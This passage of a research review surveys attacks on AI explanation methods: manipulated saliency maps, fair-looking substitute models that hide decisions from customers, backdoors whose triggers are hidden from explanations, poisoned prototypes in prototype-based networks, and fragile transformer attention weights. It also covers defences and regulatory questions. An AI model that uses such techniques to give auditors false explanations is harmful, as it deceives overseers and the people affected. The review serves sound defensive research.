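But the 18 papers without a link represent fewer than 18 separate gaps. Five describe adversarial examples for images or tabular data, and defenses against Ghorbani's attack may well help against these too, but the table wouldn't show this because it lists at most two attacks per defense. Two others concern membership inference, which needs a different kind of protection. The seven linked attacks are not necessarily solved either, because a link means only that a defense might address an attack.

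Baniecki and Biecek list fewer open problems. They found no clear defense against backdoors, data poisoning, attacks on explanations of language models, or attacks on concept-based explanations, which measure how much a prediction depends on a human idea such as "stripes". They also found few defenses for global explanations.

One attack that Baniecki and Biecek don't list among the gaps may be especially hard to stop. Le Merrer and Trédan studied the case of a company that answers customers' questions remotely and explains each decision with a fair-looking substitute model. In theory, customers can't prevent this by requesting more explanations, and in the experiments, detecting it took an impractically large number of requests.

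Schneider and colleagues' user study is one of the three entries without a link. They showed 140 people artificially manipulated explanations and asked them to judge whether a model had classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly. The 3,500 answers showed that the manipulation could deceive many of them. This is evidence that defenses are necessary, because people can't be relied on to notice a false explanation.

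### When stability helps the attacker

Most of these defenses aim to keep an explanation the same when the input changes slightly. Noppel and Wressnegger object that some attackers also want the explanation to stay the same. An attacker who seeks full disguise, for example, wants to change the prediction but keep the original saliency map. If the explanation is perfectly stable, this attacker only has to change the prediction.

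A defender could instead require the explanation to change visibly whenever the predicted class changes. That would expose this attacker but help another who wants to change both the prediction and the explanation as much as possible. Requiring stability only among inputs with the same predicted class gives no protection once the class has changed, so a defender has to decide which attacker to expect.

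Making predictions hard to change as well would ease this conflict, and adversarial training is the usual way to do it. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, compared three ordinary kinds of adversarial training with "explanation-aware" versions of each. These versions train on inputs altered to attack the explanation too, and penalise the resulting changes in it. The tests used small images in ten classes and one explanation method, Grad-CAM. Noppel retuned the attacks for each defended model, which makes the test harder than one with a fixed attack.

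Explanation-aware training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to at least 25%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 21 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training usually did at least as well under attack, and each pass through the training data took about 95 seconds, compared with about 600 for explanation-aware training. The explanation-aware models were more accurate on unaltered images.

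The difference was clearest for attacks that keep the prediction and try to turn the saliency map into a square. These attacks succeeded almost every time on undefended models and never on models with ordinary adversarial training, but they often succeeded against two of the three explanation-aware versions. Noppel has no explanation for this. The result fits Chen and colleagues' flower experiment, where ordinary adversarial training also provided most of the benefit.

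Noppel also retested three defenses from the survey's table: Chen and colleagues' method, and Tang and colleagues' and Joo and colleagues' methods, which both train on milder alterations. None stopped the square attack. Their inventors designed them for gradient-based explanations other than Grad-CAM, so the results don't refute the original experiments, but they suggest that a defense may not carry over from one explanation method to another.

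Adversarial training only partly resolves the conflict between defenders' goals. Accuracy under attack stayed below 50%, so an attacker who wants to cause a wrong prediction without changing the explanation would still often succeed.

The dissertation also points out a flaw in the stability scores researchers had used to measure success: a model that gives the same explanation for every input would score perfectly. The smoothed toy model with β = 1 comes close to this. Noppel therefore also measured how much each defended model's explanations differed from the original model's. They differed little under ordinary adversarial training.

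### Which gaps have narrowed

Pixel-level certificates and the tests of adversarial training have mostly improved protection against altered inputs, which already had the most defenses.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio, Bischl and Biecek, 2024) derives limits on how far partial dependence plots can move when someone changes the data or the model. To take a simple case, each point on the plot is an average of predictions, so if the predictions lie between 0 and 1 and an attacker replaces 5% of the rows, no point can move by more than 0.05. Such limits narrow the gap for global explanations, but the simple one is no help when an attacker alters every row a little, and an auditor who doesn't have the original data can't know how much has changed.

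Backdoors remain a serious problem. Noppel and Wressnegger expect that existing methods for removing backdoors from models would also remove many of those that target explanations, but they knew of no thorough test. Noppel has since shown that an attacker can hide a backdoor without controlling the training process. The attacker poisons a small part of the training data to plant an ordinary backdoor, and later alters each input so that the explanation doesn't highlight the trigger. The backdoor worked at least 99% of the time. The disguise required access to the trained model's internals and failed on models the attacker hadn't seen.

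People often explain transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by their attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each part of the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training methods that stabilise gradients often don't stabilise these weights and can make them more fragile. The weights in each set must add up to one, so when a model concentrates nearly all its attention on one part of the input, an attacker can move a large amount of weight at once. Removing this constraint restored the methods' benefit in their experiments, but developers can't remove it from a trained model and would have to train a new one.

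## How later researchers have used and extended the survey

Other reviews of the same field show most clearly what researchers took from the survey. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, took the most. It adopts a simplified form of Baniecki and Biecek's notation and draws papers from three earlier surveys, including theirs. The review covers more than 70 publications up to March 2024. Pachl, Langer and colleagues work at a Fraunhofer research institute in Munich and at TÜV Informationstechnik, a German company that tests and certifies IT systems.

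Pachl and colleagues also report gaps similar to those the survey lists, with few attacks on concept-based explanations and little work on text, graphs or time series. This only weakly confirms the survey's list, because they started from many of the same papers and also followed citations.

Some later researchers object to the way earlier surveys match individual defenses to individual attacks, and instead discuss how to develop a system securely at each stage of its life cycle. This objection is partly fair because Baniecki and Biecek's pairing makes some attacks look undefended when an existing defense might help. But readers can't tell from advice arranged by stage which attacks still lack a defense.

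Noppel and Wressnegger cite the survey as evidence that defenses of explanations are scarce compared with defenses of predictions. They call it "concurrent", so their classification probably wasn't based on it. Noppel later described the two reviews as complementary because Baniecki and Biecek record which methods and models each experiment attacked, while Noppel and Wressnegger focus on concepts.

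### Other ways to sort the attacks

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attacks by what the attacker can change, and by whether the prediction and the explanation stay the same. If both stay the same, there is no attack, so three kinds remain. The survey's three backdoors are one of each. Most of its other types fit the same grid:

| What the attacker can change | Only the explanation changes | Only the prediction changes | Both change |
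|---|---|---|---|
| The input | adversarial example | – | – |
| The model | model manipulation | – | – |
| The model and the input | fooling | full disguise | red herring |
| The whole system | adversarial model, trust manipulation | – | – |

The dashes mark combinations that the survey doesn't define, although researchers have tried some of them. For example, Subramanya and colleagues add a small patch to an image, designed to change the prediction without being highlighted in the saliency map. Baniecki and Biecek list this as an adversarial example, but it belongs at the top right of the grid.

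Noppel and Wressnegger also give separate definitions for a manipulated model that keeps nearly the same accuracy and one that keeps nearly the same predictions.

For defenses, they replace the survey's vague ≈ with measurable limits. One possible requirement is

distance(g(f, x), g(f, x′)) ≤ K · distance(x, x′)

for some constant K. The toy model max(x₁, x₂) can't meet this for any K, because its gradient jumps at the line x₁ = x₂. The smoothed version with β = 10 meets it with K = 5, if distance means the largest change in any one number.

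A weaker requirement is that explanations stay within a fixed distance of each other for nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers had used the name "attributional robustness" for both requirements. Two defenses described as attributionally robust may therefore offer different protection.

The two reviews seem to disagree about data poisoning. Baniecki and Biecek treat it as two established types of attack, but Noppel and Wressnegger call its relevance to explanations an open question. This is partly because Noppel and Wressnegger cover only local explanations, which excludes attacks on partial dependence plots. They also write an explanation as a function of only the input and the model. This leaves out some attacks on local explanations too, because SHAP values also depend on reference data.

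The two reviews disagree less about poisoned training data than they appear to. The survey's three examples all concern fairness metrics, while Noppel and Wressnegger doubt only that an attacker can easily steer explanations by altering training examples alone. They mention one method that does this by surrounding the targeted input with poisoned examples, but it takes a lot of effort and affects few inputs.

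In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) had already based a classification on what a person looking at the output would notice, which neither review's categories depend on. They compare the model's prediction and explanation with the ones a human would give, whereas the survey's formulas compare an explanation with the one before the attack.

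For example, an attack that changes the label on a photograph of a dog to "cat" but leaves the saliency map unchanged satisfies the survey's formula for full disguise, but anyone looking at the photograph can see the mistake. According to Vadillo and colleagues, an attacker can mislead an expert only by exploiting ambiguity. For instance, if a picture contains two objects, the explanation could highlight the less important one to justify the wrong label. A user with no expertise might accept any explanation. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to read one, so the attacker only has to change the output.

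Vadillo and colleagues also describe an attack that depends on a human mistake. Suppose a doctor misreads a scan that the model reads correctly. An attacker could alter the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor, who then has no reason to reconsider. They didn't test their scheme on people, so their claims about who would notice what are still hypotheses.

In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) describe attacks by tactics, techniques and procedures, a scheme that cybersecurity teams already use for other threats. These are roughly the attacker's goal, general method and concrete steps. The tactics they list are fairwashing, manipulating an explanation, and manipulating it through a backdoor. The survey's formulas don't include the attacker's goal, which matters because the same false SHAP chart could hide discrimination from an auditor or malware from a security analyst,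 and the two would need to look for different things.

### Birds that look like cars

In the survey, Baniecki and Biecek suggested future research on attacking intrinsically interpretable deep learning models, whose structure is meant to serve as the explanation. Many researchers consider these models safer than models explained afterwards, because such explanations may misdescribe the model. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) tested this belief on prototype-based networks, the most popular models of this kind.

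A prototype-based network classifies a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes. It might label a bird a Least Auklet because the eye resembles an eye in a training photograph of that species. The calculation has three steps:

1. A neural network turns each part of the picture into a list of numbers.
2. The model scores how similar these lists are to the stored lists of its prototypes.
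3. A final layer weights the similarity scores and adds them up for each species.

At one stage of training many of these networks, the developer replaces each stored list with the list for the most similar patch from a training photograph. People can then look at the patch and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

Baniecki and Biecek attacked this stage. They took trained bird classifiers of a type called ProtoViT and replaced each prototype with the most similar patch from a collection of car photographs. They then trained the classifiers further to recover accuracy. They also tried patches from 13 bird species that the classifiers had never seen. The table gives the accuracy in recognising birds, averaged over five runs:

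| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best manipulated classifier recognised birds with over 85% accuracy by comparing them with parts of cars. This is close to the 85.8% that ProtoViT's inventors had reported for that network with ordinary prototypes, but 1.5 percentage points below the accuracy of Baniecki and Biecek's own unmanipulated version. The smallest network lost nearly 7 points. Simply using car photographs at the normal replacement stage worked much worse, lowering accuracy by about 12.5 points on average, which may be why nobody had noticed the problem earlier.

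Some of the resulting explanations are absurd. One classifier identified a Least Auklet mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. It also matched black wings with black car doors, and blue birds with blue car parts.

The attack works because the network compares lists of numbers rather than the pictures themselves. If a patch of a car has nearly the same numbers as a patch of a bird, replacing one with the other hardly affects the calculation. Further training of the final layer can correct part of the remaining error. The user sees a picture that stands for the numbers, but very different pictures can have similar numbers.

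An auditor would presumably notice cars among a bird classifier's prototypes. The unfamiliar birds are a more realistic threat, because they look plausible and lower the two larger networks' accuracy by less than 2 points. People also tend to accept a comparison when they see some resemblance, which Baniecki and Biecek call visual confirmation bias. Their experiment shows that a classifier's high accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes are meaningful, though it doesn't prove that the original bird prototypes were misleading.

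They also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype-based network, using photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. In the disguised version, the trigger changed the diagnosis in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the network and the data. In the red herring version, where the explanation also included false evidence for the new diagnosis, the trigger changed the diagnosis in 78% to 97% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0 to about 6 percentage points.

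These success rates count only changed predictions. Baniecki and Biecek measured the explanations separately, using a score for how much they differed from the original model's. Adding the trigger raised this score by a factor of about 1.3 in the disguised version and 26 in the red herring version. Sometimes the disguise failed and the explanation highlighted the trigger.

Inspecting all the prototypes in advance wouldn't immediately reveal such a backdoor, because they come from images without the trigger. PIP-Net's inventors had reported another safeguard, that the model could recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to classify them. This failed in Baniecki and Biecek's tests, where the medical models treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

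These results undermine the belief that prototype-based networks are safer than ordinary ones, but they don't apply to every interpretable model. PIP-Net has no replacement stage, so the car attack can't work on it. Short rule lists and linear models with few features have no hidden comparison of this kind.

Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to do better. These models first predict concepts that people have named and labelled, such as "black wing", and then use only those concepts to choose a class. An attacker can't swap the concepts for car parts in the same way, and a person can check whether a named concept is in the picture. But Baniecki and Biecek knew of no research on backdoors in these models, so they based their recommendation on the models' design rather than on a test.

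In 2021, before the survey appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a simple adversarial example and poisoned data could break ProtoPNet, the first well-known prototype-based network. The survey lists ProtoPNet as a possible target in its agenda, but its table of attacks doesn't include their paper.

### The rest of the research agenda

Baniecki and Biecek also wanted researchers to attack newer explanation methods and to design attacks that get around defenses. Noppel made some progress on the second goal by retuning attacks for each defended model. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) study attacks on cybersecurity classifiers that worsen the predictions and destabilise the SHAP explanations that analysts rely on. This extends the tests to a new setting, but SHAP was already one of the most attacked explanation methods.

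**Transformers and language models.** The survey called for tests of explanations for transformers, including those that process images. The bird experiment is one such test, because ProtoViT is built on an image transformer. Mehrpanah and colleagues' work on attention weights is another. In 2024, Sourati and colleagues tested prototype-based text classifiers on altered texts and found that training on such texts made the classifiers more robust. That year, Pachl and colleagues still considered explanations of language models underexplored. The survey and these studies mainly concern models that sort inputs into classes, a much narrower task than conversation.

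**Software and benchmarks.** Baniecki and Biecek proposed a shared test of how secure explanations are, and open-source software that implements the published attacks and defenses. Their bird study illustrates why a shared test would help. Researchers hadn't trained prototype-based networks on ImageNet, the usual dataset for comparing image classifiers, and had mostly used the same collections of bird and car images. Baniecki and Biecek therefore couldn't run the standard robustness tests on ProtoViT and PIP-Net. They also didn't compare their attacks with earlier ones on such networks, which they considered too different.

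The survey proposed a catalogue of harms and near misses from explanation methods in use, modelled on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The attacks in the survey's tables are researchers' experiments, which show that an attack is possible but not how often anyone uses it. A catalogue could help measure that, but it would miss the most successful attacks because nobody would report them. For example, a lender's false explanation might satisfy an auditor and leave the lender's decisions unchanged.

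**Human users.** Baniecki and Biecek warned that an attacker could exploit information overload, since more explanations don't always help people understand a model better. They also expected new attacks on systems that let users ask follow-up questions. Their later argument about confirmation bias relies on other researchers' studies of human perception. They didn't ask bird experts or doctors to inspect the manipulated models, so it is unknown how many people the false prototypes would fool.

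Baniecki and Biecek did much of this later work themselves, including *Birds look like cars* and the study of limits on partial dependence plots. Their work is evidence that they pursued their agenda, but not that the agenda changed what other researchers chose to study.

### The legal questions

Baniecki and Biecek ended their agenda by asking how attacks on explanations fit into laws such as the EU's AI Act. They were particularly concerned about "XAI-washing", in which a company claims to use explanation methods to meet a legal requirement but supplies explanations that aren't authentic.

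The AI Act wasn't yet law when the survey appeared. Pachl and colleagues point out that the Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, and that such rules are one reason companies adopt explanation methods. The high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

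The delay gives regulators more time to decide how to check an explanation, but leaves open what they should check. A company could give them a readable, complete but false explanation of a model that passes every accuracy test.

The survey raises the same problem for the four-fifths rule, an American guideline for detecting discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer accepts 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, so the employer fails. If the employer leaves 20 of the accepted men out of the records, the data show 40 of 80 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is now exactly 80% of the men's, so the employer passes even though its decisions are the same.

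An auditor could prevent this by obtaining the complete records independently. Checking an explanation is harder, because the auditor may also need access to the model and control over how the explanation method runs. Noppel and Wressnegger say it is an open research question how, and to what extent, public authorities can verify the inner workings of such a system.
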